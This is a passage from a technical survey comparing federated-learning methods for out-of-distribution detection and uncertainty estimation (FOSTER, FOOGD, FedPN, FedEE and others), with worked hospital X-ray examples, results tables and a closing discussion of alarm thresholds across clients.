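FOSTER adds little work for the clients, since the server trains the generator and the clients only run it. The clients must download the generator and send their heads to the server. Yu and colleagues say the feature extractor can stay private because the generator learns only from the heads.

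### When another client knows the answer

FOSTER trains the general hospital's model to be uncertain about tumours, although they are well represented in the federation's data as a whole. In *FOOGD*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that a federated detector should find inputs that belong to none of the clients' classes, without rejecting classes that other clients have. FOSTER's training target therefore suits the hospital's own model but not one that serves the whole federation.

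Suppose the general hospital's model gives its top class a probability of 95% for an image of pneumonia, 90% for tuberculosis, 60% for a collapsed lung and 50% for a tumour. If only the hospital's own diseases, pneumonia and tuberculosis, count as ordinary, the model is less certain about the collapsed lung than about both ordinary images, so AUROC is 1. If the tumour also counts as ordinary, the model is less certain about the collapsed lung than about two of the three ordinary images, and AUROC falls to 0.67.

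FOSTER's tests do not measure this drawback. Each client's ordinary test images came from its own classes and the OOD images came from other datasets, so no client was tested on a class that only another client held. However, the design limits the conflict to the heads. The generated vectors enter the network after the feature extractor, so the loss on them does not directly keep the extractor from learning features that the cancer centre needs.

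FOSTER also depends on skew across clients to generate its artificial unknowns. If every client holds every class, FOSTER has no missing classes to generate and reduces to training with personal heads.

### Learning the gradient of the log density

FOOGD avoids artificial unknowns by estimating where the federation's features are dense. It trains a second network, called a score model, to approximate the gradient

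$$s(z)\approx\nabla_z\log p(z),$$

where $z=f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ and $p$ is the density of such vectors. ("Score" here is a statistical term for this gradient, not an uncertainty score.) The gradient points towards regions where features are more common. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, it is $-(z-\mu)$, so its length equals the distance from the mean. A model of the gradient also avoids having to make the density integrate to 1, which is hard with a neural network.

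To train the score model, a client adds random noise $v$ of strength $\sigma$ to a feature vector, giving $\tilde z=z+\sigma v$, and asks the model to point back towards $z$:

$$\ell_{\text{DSM}}=\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big\|s(\tilde z,\sigma)+\frac{\tilde z-z}{\sigma^2}\Big\|^2 .$$

If $z=2$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $v=1$, the noisy value is 2.5 and the target is −2. Different originals can produce the same noisy vector, so the model's best prediction is the average direction back to them. That average is the gradient of the log density of the noisy features.

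This loss gives the model little to learn from where features are sparse. FOOGD therefore also generates features by starting from random noise $z^0$ and following the model's gradient, with fresh noise $w^t$ at each step:

$$z^t=z^{t-1}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,s(z^{t-1},\sigma)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,w^t .$$

The generated features should be distributed like the real ones. A second loss, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, measures the difference between the two sets. The full training loss for the score model is

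$$\ell=(1-\lambda_m)\,\ell_{\text{DSM}}+\lambda_m\,\ell_{\text{MMD}},$$

with $\lambda_m=0.5$ in the main experiments. The detector flags an image if the gradient at its features is long:

$$\|s(f(x))\|>t .$$

Liao and colleagues write the threshold $t$ as $-\tau$, with $\tau$ negative.

The server averages both the classifiers and the score models, weighted by dataset size. Clients must upload an extra network in every round and generate features during training. They must also share a feature extractor so that their densities describe the same features. FOOGD also trains the extractor to produce similar features for an image and an altered copy of it. This step is mainly meant to improve accuracy when images change in appearance, and leaving it out changed the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by at most 0.013.

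### Averaged gradients are not the pooled gradient

The denoising loss is an average over examples, so the clients' losses, weighted by dataset size, add up to the loss on pooled features. A score model that minimised this sum would learn the gradient of the pooled density. FedAvg only approximates that result, because the clients' models drift apart between averaging rounds.

However, the error bound that Liao and colleagues give for FOOGD describes the global score model as the average of the clients' gradients:

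$$\sum_k w_k\nabla\log p_k(z)=\nabla\log\prod_k p_k(z)^{w_k}.$$

This belongs to a weighted product of the clients' densities. The pooled density is their weighted sum, whose gradient is

$$\nabla\log\sum_kw_kp_k(z)=\sum_kr_k(z)\nabla\log p_k(z),\qquad r_k(z)=\frac{w_kp_k(z)}{\sum_jw_jp_j(z)}.$$

The weights $r_k(z)$ depend on the input, as the density weights of Kovalchuk and colleagues do.

Suppose two clients hold equal amounts of data with one-dimensional features. Each client's features are Gaussian with variance 1, centred on −3 for one client and 3 for the other.

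| Feature value | Length of the averaged gradient | Length of the pooled gradient | Negative log of the pooled density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, typical of one client | 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0, midway between the clients | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6, beyond both clients | 6 | 3 | 6.1 |

The averaged gradient makes the midpoint, where neither client has much data, look like the most familiar of the three values. The pooled gradient is also 0 there, because a gradient vanishes at a low point between two peaks as well as at the peaks. The density itself ranks all three values correctly. Liao and colleagues argue that the gradient gets longer as the density falls, which is true for a single Gaussian but not in general. In many dimensions, an unfamiliar image may rarely land near a low point between peaks, so the problem could be small in practice.

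### A shared Gaussian mixture

FedGMM estimates the density directly. Liao and colleagues describe it as a federated version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a mixture of Gaussians,

$$p(z)=\sum_m\pi_m\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_m,\Sigma_m),$$

and it flags inputs that have a low probability under the mixture.

Expectation-maximisation alternates between calculating how likely each example is to have come from each Gaussian and using these probabilities as weights to recompute the means and covariances. It suits federated training because recomputing the means and covariances requires only weighted sums over examples. If each hospital sends its sums, the server can add them and get the same update as from pooled data, including the between-client variance.

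The proportions $\pi_m$ determine which meaning of "out of distribution" applies. If one Gaussian represents tumours, a tumour has a high density when the server uses the proportions for the whole federation. It has a low density when the general hospital uses its own proportions, because that Gaussian then has a weight of 0.

A Gaussian mixture needs no extra neural network, but its covariance matrices can be large. With 128 features, each full matrix has 8,256 distinct entries. Liao and colleagues object that Gaussians capture the data only roughly. They report no results for FedGMM, so their experiments do not show whether the score model is a better detector.

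### How FedAvg's detection changes with skew

Liao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how label skew affects OOD detection under FedAvg. They divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among ten clients at three values of Dirichlet α. If α is the concentration parameter for each client's share of a class, the shares average 10%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points at α = 5, 12 at α = 0.5 and 21 at α = 0.1. In every round, all ten clients trained a WideResNet for five passes over their local data.

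Every client was tested on the same OOD images, which were cropped scene photographs from the LSUN dataset. The mix of classes in the ordinary test images differed between clients. The results are averaged over three training runs and over clients, with clients weighted by dataset size. The table also includes a score model that Liao and colleagues trained on the features of the same FedAvg network, which they left unchanged. "Missed" is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate.

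| Dataset and α | FedAvg accuracy | AUROC, MSP | Missed, MSP | AUROC, score model | Missed, score model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5.0 | 86.5% | 0.854 | 38.2% | 0.970 | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 86.6% | 0.842 | 43.7% | 0.958 | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 68.0% | 0.581 | 83.4% | 0.885 | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 5.0 | 61.4% | 0.706 | 72.7% | 0.771 | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 58.3% | 0.709 | 72.8% | 0.773 | 68.9% |
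| CIFAR-100, 0.1 | 51.7% | 0.672 | 78.4% | 0.829 | 56.1% |

FedAvg's AUROC falls mostly between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it drops by 0.012 between α = 5 and α = 0.5, then by 0.261 between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. On CIFAR-100, it hardly changes over the first interval and drops by 0.037 over the second. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern, so the large drop in detection coincides with a much worse classifier. With no values between 0.5 and 0.1, we can't tell whether the decline there is gradual or sudden.

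The LSUN crops were also the hardest of the five OOD sets tested at α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. FedAvg scored 0.621 on house numbers, 0.662 on textures, and 0.763 and 0.770 on two other sets of scenes. Its average over all five was 0.679. The paper reports results for the other four sets only at α = 0.1, so the size of the fall on other kinds of images is unknown.

The score model's results suggest that the main problem at α = 0.1 is the classifier's output. On CIFAR-10, the same network gave an AUROC of 0.581 with MSP and 0.885 with the score model, so its features still held most of the information needed to recognise the scenes. This conflicts with Liao and colleagues' statement that adding a score model without changing the network improves detection only slightly. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was smaller, about 0.06, at the two weaker levels of skew.

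These tests gave every client the same unfamiliar images, but clients are unlikely to encounter the same ones in practice. *FIDAL* (2026), a study of how federated clients can choose images for labelling, includes a dataset in which experts marked naturally occurring artefacts in medical images. The frequency and kinds of artefact differed between scanners. A good average AUROC on a shared OOD set could therefore hide poor detection at a hospital whose scanner produces an unusual kind of artefact.

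### Trained detectors on the same data

The next table compares several methods on the same data and LSUN crops. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of OOD images missed. FedLN and FedATOL adapt methods designed for pooled data. FedLN fixes the length of the logit vector during training, and FedATOL trains on generated unknowns. FedRoD gives each client a personal head as well as the global one. FedLN, FedATOL, FedRoD and FOSTER all use MSP as their score.

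| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 5 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 5 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLN | 0.909; 33.3% | 0.896; 39.3% | 0.841; 56.1% | 0.759; 69.2% | 0.734; 68.3% | 0.748; 66.9% |
| FedATOL | 0.953; 19.7% | 0.935; 27.9% | 0.862; 49.5% | 0.605; 80.3% | 0.793; 70.1% | 0.816; 65.3% |
| FedRoD | 0.867; 36.1% | 0.865; 37.0% | 0.810; 48.0% | 0.678; 74.9% | 0.695; 70.1% | 0.730; 66.3% |
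| FOSTER | 0.862; 36.4% | 0.839; 42.0% | 0.774; 47.4% | 0.655; 76.9% | 0.687; 73.3% | 0.754; 61.3% |
| FedAvg with FOOGD | 0.978; 12.0% | 0.965; 17.8% | 0.912; 35.3% | 0.840; 57.7% | 0.864; 55.7% | 0.914; 36.4% |
| FedSDWC | 0.913; 29.7% | 0.909; 30.7% | 0.888; 32.6% | 0.795; 58.9% | 0.798; 60.6% | 0.792; 61.1% |

FOOGD has the highest AUROC in every column. On CIFAR-100, as skew increases, its detection AUROC rises from 0.840 to 0.914 while its classification accuracy falls from 65.0% to 53.8%.

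FOSTER performs worse here than in its own paper. On CIFAR-10, it scores below FedRoD at all three levels of skew. On CIFAR-100, it scores below FedRoD at α = 5 but above it at α = 0.1. This would be expected if FOSTER needs some classes to be missing from clients' data.

Some of FOOGD's advantage comes from comparing a trained detector with MSP, a weak score. Liao and colleagues also tried other scores with FedRoD on CIFAR-10. At α = 0.1, the AUROC was 0.810 for MSP, 0.856 for the energy score, 0.896 for ASH and 0.918 for FOOGD. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before it computes a score, so it requires no extra training or communication. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, ASH missed 51% of the OOD images and FOOGD missed 33%, a much larger difference than in AUROC.

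None of the tables for FOSTER, FOOGD or FedSDWC includes an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, so we cannot tell whether a trained detector would beat an ensemble of several global models, which gave the best detection in the experiments of Linsner and colleagues. The score model does need less computation in its final stage, since each image takes one pass through the classifier and one through a smaller network that works on the classifier's features.

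### Separating an object from its background

*FedSDWC* tries to separate the features that define a class, such as an animal's shape, from those that vary, such as the background. Because the separation is imperfect, the model lets the varying features weakly influence the class. During training, it adds noise to the varying features and penalises any resulting change in the prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Three small networks estimate the underlying factors. The server averages the whole model as in FedAvg, so clients upload these networks too, but no generator.

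The method detects out-of-distribution data almost as well when client data is more skewed. As α drops from 5 to 0.1, its AUROC falls by 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.002 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, it misses slightly fewer LSUN crops than FOOGD, although its AUROC is lower than FOOGD's.

*FedSDWC* reports the best detection results across datasets and levels of skew, but its detection tables leave out FOOGD, which appears in its accuracy tables and has a higher AUROC than FedSDWC at every level of skew on both CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR-10 results at α = 0.5 and α = 5 also leave out FedATOL, which scored higher than FedSDWC at both. Most of the baseline figures match those of Liao and colleagues to the second decimal place, which suggests that the researchers copied them instead of rerunning the baselines. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FedSDWC had a higher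 AUROC than FOOGD (0.968 against 0.952) but missed more of the OOD images (25.5% against 22.2%).

The ablation test moderately supports using a weak influence. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the AUROC for LSUN crops was 0.888 with a weak influence and 0.861 with none. For textures, a full influence was best, at 0.887 compared with 0.879 for a weak one.

### Detectors on pretrained networks

A federation can also start from a network that someone else has trained on a very large dataset. CLIP, a common choice, learned from images and their captions and converts both into vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector $u(x)$ with the vector $t_c$ for the name of each class. Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns these similarities into a familiarity score:

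$$S(x)=\max_c\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u(x),t_c)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(u(x),t_j)/T\big)},$$

where $T$ is a temperature that sets how sharply the probabilities differ. A low value suggests that the image matches none of the names well.

This score needs no training images from the clients, so label skew cannot affect it. The general hospital could put "lung tumour" on its list of names without having any tumour images, and the score might then not mark a tumour as unfamiliar. The hospitals would only have to share the list and agree on a copy of CLIP. That copy would also have to work well on chest X-rays, and results on everyday photographs do not show that it would.

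*FA* (2025) reports results for such detectors without federated training. Its ordinary images came from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its OOD images came from four other datasets.

| Detector | Average AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.907 | 42.6% |
| GL-MCM | 0.909 | 35.0% |
| CLIPN | 0.932 | 30.2% |
| CLIP-based classifier with MSP | 0.747 | 76.2% |
| CLIP-based classifier with energy score | 0.885 | 54.8% |

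GL-MCM and CLIPN, like MCM, need no training on the ImageNet task. Their results cannot be compared directly with FOOGD's because the images, classes and networks differ, but they show that a pretrained network can detect OOD inputs fairly well before any client has trained it.

Skew can become a problem again as soon as clients adapt the network. In federated prompt learning, clients keep CLIP's main weights fixed and train a few vectors that replace ordinary words in the text. This keeps uploads small, but each client still adjusts its vectors to its own classes. According to *FOCoOp* (2025), existing methods of this kind, including FedOTP and PromptFolio, improve accuracy but almost fail to detect OOD samples. FOCoOp adapts prompts with the aim of improving both accuracy and OOD detection.

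A federation can also use OOD detection to decide when to learn new classes. In *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a frozen vision transformer, another kind of pretrained image network, and train only prompts, their matching keys and a classifier. An OOD detector at each client signals that a new task has arrived, and the server then groups the new data to estimate how many classes they contain. In the hospital example, a run of images showing collapsed lungs could lead the federation to add a fourth disease. A false alarm would cause a different problem here than in diagnosis, because the server might create a new class for images that another hospital had already labelled.

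## Unknown to one client or unknown to all

The general hospital's own training data include neither lung tumours nor collapsed lungs. The hospital should use the global model for a tumour, since the cancer centre's data cover tumours. It should leave a collapsed lung to a radiologist because no client has data on it.

In *Dirichlet-based Uncertainty Quantification for Personalized Federated Learning with Improved Posterior Networks*, by Kotelevskii, Horváth and colleagues, each client keeps a local model and the global model, and consults the local one first. The local model's epistemic uncertainty determines what the client checks next.

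| Local epistemic uncertainty | Next check | X-ray at the general hospital | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Local aleatoric uncertainty is low | Clear pneumonia | Use the local model |
| Low | Local aleatoric uncertainty is high | Could be pneumonia or tuberculosis | Abstain |
| High | Global total uncertainty is low | Tumour | Use the global model |
| High | Global total uncertainty is high | Collapsed lung | Abstain |

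The ambiguous X-ray does not go to the global model because the hospital already has many similar images, and the uncertainty comes from the image itself. This rule assumes that the local model is better wherever it has enough data, since a model fitted to all clients may be biased for any one of them. The assumption is less reliable for a client with only a few dozen patients.

### From a density to a distribution over probabilities

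An ordinary classifier can give 50% pneumonia and 50% tuberculosis both for an ambiguous image and for an unfamiliar one. FedPN, the method of Kotelevskii and colleagues, separates the two by producing a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities of each image. It adapts the Natural Posterior Network, a method for pooled data, and works as follows:

1. An encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into features $z=g(x)$.
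2. A density model gives $p(z)$, which is high where training features are common.
3. A head gives class probabilities $f_c(z)$.
4. The Dirichlet parameter for each class $c$ is $\alpha_c=1+p(z)f_c(z)$.

The density acts like a count of similar training images, which the head divides among the classes. When the density is close to 0, every parameter stays near 1 and all classes are equally likely. The product rule of Hasan and colleagues works only if uninformed clients return to the prior in this way, which ordinary classifiers often do not do.

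With $K$ classes, $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$, and $\psi$ for the digamma function (close to the logarithm for large values), the aleatoric score is the expected entropy of the class probabilities:

$$A=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big[\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big].$$

The epistemic score is either the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself or the negative log of the density $p(z)$. The Dirichlet entropy is

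$$E=\log\frac{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}-\sum_{c=1}^{K}(\alpha_c-1)\big[\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big].$$

It can be negative because it is the entropy of a continuous distribution. For three diseases, the formulas give:

| X-ray | Density | Dirichlet parameters | Aleatoric score | Dirichlet entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pneumonia | 98 | 99, 1, 1 | 0.10 | −7.2 |
| Pneumonia or tuberculosis | 98 | 50, 50, 1 | 0.73 | −5.2 |
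| Unfamiliar | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | −0.7 |

The aleatoric score is even higher for the unfamiliar image than for the ambiguous one, so the client has to rule out unfamiliarity first. The Dirichlet entropy also differs between two equally familiar images, whereas the density is the same for both. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that the two epistemic scores behaved similarly and used the log density in their main experiments.

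### One encoder, two heads and two densities

The clients first use FedAvg to train the encoder, a global head and a global density model. Each client then freezes the encoder and trains a local head and a local density model from scratch on its own data. The global and local density models therefore use the same features and differ only in their training data.

The density models are normalising flows, which reshape a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps until it fits the data. Kotelevskii, Nandakumar and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the same paper, put their size at about 5,000 parameters, against 55,000 for the smaller of the two classifiers they use. They fit one flow per class and add them up:

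$$p(z)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(z\mid c).$$

For a local density, $p(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's own data. At the general hospital, $p(c)$ is 0 for tumours, so a tumour image should get a low local density even though the shared encoder has learned from tumour images. The global density uses the same $p(c)$ for every class.

### Why the training loss had to change

The original Natural Posterior Network learns its density through the classification loss. For an image with correct class $y$, the loss is $\psi(\alpha_0)-\psi(\alpha_y)$. Replacing the digamma function with a logarithm gives approximately

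$$\log K+\log\left[1+\frac{p(z)\big(\tfrac1K-f_y(z)\big)}{1+p(z)f_y(z)}\right].$$

If the head considers all classes equally likely, $f_y=1/K$ and the density disappears from the formula. Training then has no reason to raise the density, however many such images the client holds. If $f_y$ is below $1/K$, the loss even falls as the density falls, although the image comes from the training set. The exact loss shows much the same pattern for three classes:

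| Probability of the correct class | Loss at density 0 | Loss at density 3 | Loss at density 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.23 |

In the middle row, the exact loss still rewards a higher density, but only weakly. A hospital with many ambiguous X-rays could therefore assign them a low density, treat them as unfamiliar, and send them to the global model instead of abstaining.

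Kotelevskii and colleagues make two changes. They stop the classification loss from adjusting the density model, and they train that model directly to give the training features a high density:

$$\text{loss}=\big[\psi(\alpha_0)-\psi(\alpha_y)\big]_{\text{density model fixed}}-\lambda E-\gamma\log p(z).$$

The middle term, taken from the original method, discourages overly concentrated distributions. The experiments set $\lambda=0$, which removes it, and $\gamma=0.01$.

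Kotelevskii and colleagues tested the change on three clusters of equal size, one of which had randomly mixed labels. The estimated density of the mixed cluster fell as the number of classes grew under the original loss, but not under the new one. In the preprint, they also shuffled the labels of the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST. The aleatoric score clearly separated these digits from the others, but the log density did not. A client would therefore abstain on the digits with shuffled labels, as intended, rather than use the global model.

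### Results with two or three classes per client

The main experiments divided seven image datasets among 20 clients, each with two or three classes and about the same amount of data. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the three MedMNIST sets contain small medical images. For each client, "missing classes" are those that only other clients hold. Kotelevskii and colleagues label them OOD, although they are unfamiliar to that client rather than to all clients. The figures are accuracies averaged over clients.

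| Dataset | FedAvg, own classes | FedAvg, missing classes | FedPN local model only, own classes | FedPN with switching, own classes | FedPN with switching, missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.6% | 82.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.4% | 55.2% | 95.7% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| MedMNIST-A | 58.1% | 47.5% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| MedMNIST-C | 49.5% | 45.5% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 88.7% |
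| MedMNIST-S | 38.9% | 34.8% | 90.7% | 86.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.6% | 23.3% | 75.1% | 59.1% | 28.8% |
| SVHN | 80.6% | 76.7% | 92.2% | 87.1% | 62.2% |

On an even mix of a client's own and missing classes, FedPN was the most accurate of eight methods on every dataset except SVHN, where FedAvg reached 78.3% and FedPN 73.4%. Six of the other methods were forms of personalised training without a switch. One of them, FedRep, scored 0% on missing classes throughout, so it could not exceed about 50% on the mix.

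Switching explains only part of FedPN's lead over FedAvg, and on MedMNIST-A most of the gain on missing classes comes from a better global model. A local head almost never predicts a class absent from its training data, so nearly all correct answers on missing classes must come from the global model. FedPN's global model must therefore have classified about 95% or more of these images correctly, twice the rate of the FedAvg baseline.

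The same reasoning gives a minimum for how often the local density flags images of classes missing from a client's data. Such an image can be classified correctly only if the density flags it first, so the density must have flagged at least about 98% of them on MNIST, 95% on MedMNIST-A and 62% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 the minimum is only 29%, but the true rate could be much higher, because the global model may have misclassified many of the flagged images. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that on CIFAR-10 either the density separates the images poorly or the threshold was badly chosen.

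Switching also lowers accuracy on familiar inputs. Clients set the threshold by treating a fixed share of their own data, typically 10%, as outliers. This sends some familiar images to the global model, which is usually less accurate on them than the client's own model. On FashionMNIST, accuracy on a client's own classes fell from 95.7% to 84.3%.

These experiments include no image that is new to every client, so they do not test the last row of the decision table. The rule also makes that row the hardest to get right, because the client abstains on a collapsed lung only if both models are uncertain. If the local density flags 95% of collapsed lungs and the global model is uncertain about 40% of those, only 38% reach a radiologist. The global check may be the weaker of the two under strong skew. In Liao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, a check based on the FedAvg model's top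 probability missed 83% of the unfamiliar scenes. FedPN's global density might do better, but this needs testing.

### Combining the two heads instead of switching

A client can also merge the two models' evidence. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Federated Disentangling Network for Non-IID Domain Feature*, do this for clients with the same classes but different-looking images. Their network, RFedDis, has a shared encoder, a global head and a local head. Each head assigns a belief $b_c$ to every class and an uncertainty $u$, which together add up to 1. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine evidence, then gives

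$$b_c\propto b_c^{G}b_c^{L}+b_c^{G}u^{L}+b_c^{L}u^{G},\qquad u\propto u^{G}u^{L},$$

where $G$ and $L$ stand for the global and local heads, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the general hospital sees a tumour. The local head has an uncertainty of 0.9 and a belief of 0.1 in pneumonia, while the global head has a belief of 0.9 in tumour and an uncertainty of 0.1. The combined belief in tumour is 0.89, so merging the heads works as well as switching between them. But if the local head mistakes the tumour for pneumonia with a belief of 0.9, the combined belief is 0.47 for each disease, and the combined uncertainty is only 0.05, lower than the 0.1 of either head. A hospital that relied on $u$ to raise an alarm would miss this conflict, though the entropy of the combined beliefs would reveal it.

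### Global uncertainty on health data

FedPN's switching rule prioritises a client's own model on familiar inputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Health Data*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested whether personalised models also give better uncertainty on such inputs. They used records of heart patients from four hospitals, along with the skin images and motion recordings later used to test FedEE. They compared global models with several kinds of personalised model. The simplest is fine-tuning, in which each client trains the finished global model for a few more passes on its own data.

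The table gives results for the predictive entropy of a single network. The AUROC measures how well entropy separates wrong predictions from correct ones. The last three columns give performance after discarding the most uncertain 40% of the test data.

| Dataset | AUROC, pooled training | AUROC, FedAvg | AUROC, fine-tuned | Retained data, pooled training | Retained data, FedAvg | Retained data, fine-tuned |
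|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.621 | 0.596 | 0.682 | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.851 |
| Skin images | 0.748 | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.860 | 0.827 | 0.920 |
| Motion recordings | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.866 | 0.980 |

Fine-tuning improved every result and even beat training on pooled data. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that federated training gives worse uncertainty estimates than pooled training, but on skin images FedAvg detected errors better than the pooled model. The retained-data figures partly reflect a better classifier, since fine-tuning raised performance on all the motion data from 0.780 to 0.877. The AUROC depends only on how the errors rank by uncertainty, so it is better evidence about the uncertainty estimates.

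The effect of personalisation depended on the method. FedBN, which keeps each client's batch normalisation layers local, raised the AUROC on heart disease from 0.596 to 0.685 but lowered it slightly on motion recordings, from 0.769 to 0.762. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the clients' labels, which local normalisation cannot correct. An ensemble of five fine-tuned models did better than a single one on all three datasets, with AUROCs of 0.697, 0.866 and 0.907.

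### Local exits on a shared network

Zhang and colleagues designed FedEE to give each client a personal ensemble with less computation and memory. It attaches small classifiers, called early exits, to intermediate layers of the network. Each exit makes its own prediction, and the client averages these with the network's final prediction and computes the entropy of the result. The server averages the clients' main networks as usual, but the exits never leave the client. The client runs the network only once for each new input. For the motion data, the exits add about 1% to a network of 953,000 parameters, while an ensemble of five separate networks is five times the size of that network.

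On motion recordings, FedEE detected errors with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.769 for FedAvg's single network and 0.788 for five global models. A version with shared exits reached only 0.782, so nearly all of the gain comes from making the exits personal. However, these results compare a personalised method with global ones. Fine-tuning the FedAvg network gave 0.878, higher than FedEE without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, FedEE scored 0.896 and the ensemble of five networks 0.907, so FedEE's advantage over a fine-tuned ensemble is mainly that it uses fewer resources.

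Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with global uncertainty at one client whose mix of classes differs from the federation's. The global model gave similar entropies to that client's correct and wrong predictions, whereas a personalised model separated them better. One client is weak evidence, but their heart-sound results also support the finding. One of the six clients in the heart-sound data holds two thirds of the training data and gets most of the weight in the usual average, so weighting all six equally shows how the small clients fare.

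| Method | AUROC for errors, weighted by client size | AUROC for errors, clients counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, single network | 0.772 | 0.677 |
| Five global models | 0.871 | 0.716 |
| FedEE | 0.885 | 0.757 |

Global models' uncertainty estimates were much less reliable at small clients than the usual average suggests. Personal exits reduced this gap but did not remove it, perhaps because small clients also have little data to train them. In *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026) warn of the same danger, which they call silent local failures.

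### Sharper at home or broader across the federation

A client that relies only on a personal score gets better warnings about its own kinds of input, but it also gets an alarm for every class missing from its own data. Suppose 100 X-rays arrive at the general hospital: 90 show pneumonia or tuberculosis, eight show tumours and two show collapsed lungs. A perfect local detector flags all ten tumours and collapsed lungs, although the global model could diagnose the eight tumours. A perfect global detector flags only the two collapsed lungs. Real global scores are far from perfect, and the health studies suggest they are least reliable at the clients that differ most from the rest.

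Zhang and colleagues' error-detection results, in both papers, support personal uncertainty on familiar data, but the evidence for missing classes is FedPN's accuracy, which shows that a local density can recognise most of them on simple images. A fine-tuned classifier may not do the same, since Chen and colleagues found that retraining a single head hardly changed the entropy on OOD images.

Only FedEE's motion experiment compares all three kinds of input: a client's own test recordings, recordings of other people in the federation, and recordings from a separate dataset. Entropy rose in that order. In principle, two entropy thresholds could then determine whether to use the local model, use the global model or abstain. However, Zhang and colleagues report AUROC only for the separate dataset, so it is unclear how much the two kinds of unfamiliar input overlap in entropy. Other people's recordings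 may also show activities that the client already has, which would make them a milder shift than a missing class.

### When a client's data change

One reason to measure uncertainty, according to Koutsoubis and colleagues, is that data may shift after deployment. The FedPN and FedEE studies did not follow a client through such a shift. FedEE's test on other people's recordings comes closest, because it resembles what happens when a sensor passes to a new wearer.

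A switching rule should handle some changes without retraining, whereas a hospital that kept only a fine-tuned model would have no global model to fall back on. If the general hospital opens a cancer ward, its local density will flag the new tumours, and the global model can diagnose them. If it buys the same type of scanner the clinic uses, its scans of familiar diseases may also go to the global model.

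A change in the mix of familiar diseases can cause false alarms. FedPN multiplies each class's density by that class's share of the client's training data, so rare diseases get lower densities. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of a hospital's pneumonia X-rays and 40% of its tuberculosis X-rays, and the hospital sends flagged X-rays to the global model. If 14% of patients have tuberculosis and the rest have pneumonia, the hospital sends about 10% of its X-rays. If an outbreak raises the tuberculosis share to half, the hospital sends 22.5%, even though both diseases are familiar.

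A change in diagnostic criteria would go unnoticed, because it alters the correct labels but not the images. Retraining can also remove a valid alarm. If the hospital refits its density on all incoming X-rays without labelling them, collapsed lungs no longer score as unusual, even though the head still has no class for them. The local model would then diagnose them itself instead of passing them to the global model.

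## Setting one alarm threshold for many clients

Even when a detector has a high AUROC, someone still has to choose the uncertainty score above which an X-ray goes to a radiologist. A common choice is the score that 95% of inputs like those the federation trained on fall below. That 95% may be an average over very different clients.

Suppose the general hospital and the chest clinic use the same global model and threshold, and each receives 200 familiar X-rays a day. The threshold accepts 95% of them on average, but 99% at the general hospital and 91% at the clinic. With false-alarm rates of 1% and 9%, radiologists unnecessarily check two familiar X-rays a day at the general hospital and 18 at the clinic.

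### Shared and local thresholds

Separate thresholds would even out the false alarms but can make detection uneven. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Known X-rays have a mean score of 0 at the general hospital and 0.99 at the clinic, which reproduces the rates above. Collapsed lungs have a mean score of 3 at both, because both run the same model on similar images.

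| Threshold | False alarms, general hospital | False alarms, clinic | Collapsed lungs flagged, general hospital | Collapsed lungs flagged, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (2.33) | 1% | 9% | 75% | 75% |
| Local (1.64 and 2.63) | 5% | 5% | 91% | 64% |

A local threshold halves the clinic's unnecessary work, but the clinic then misses over a third of its collapsed lungs.

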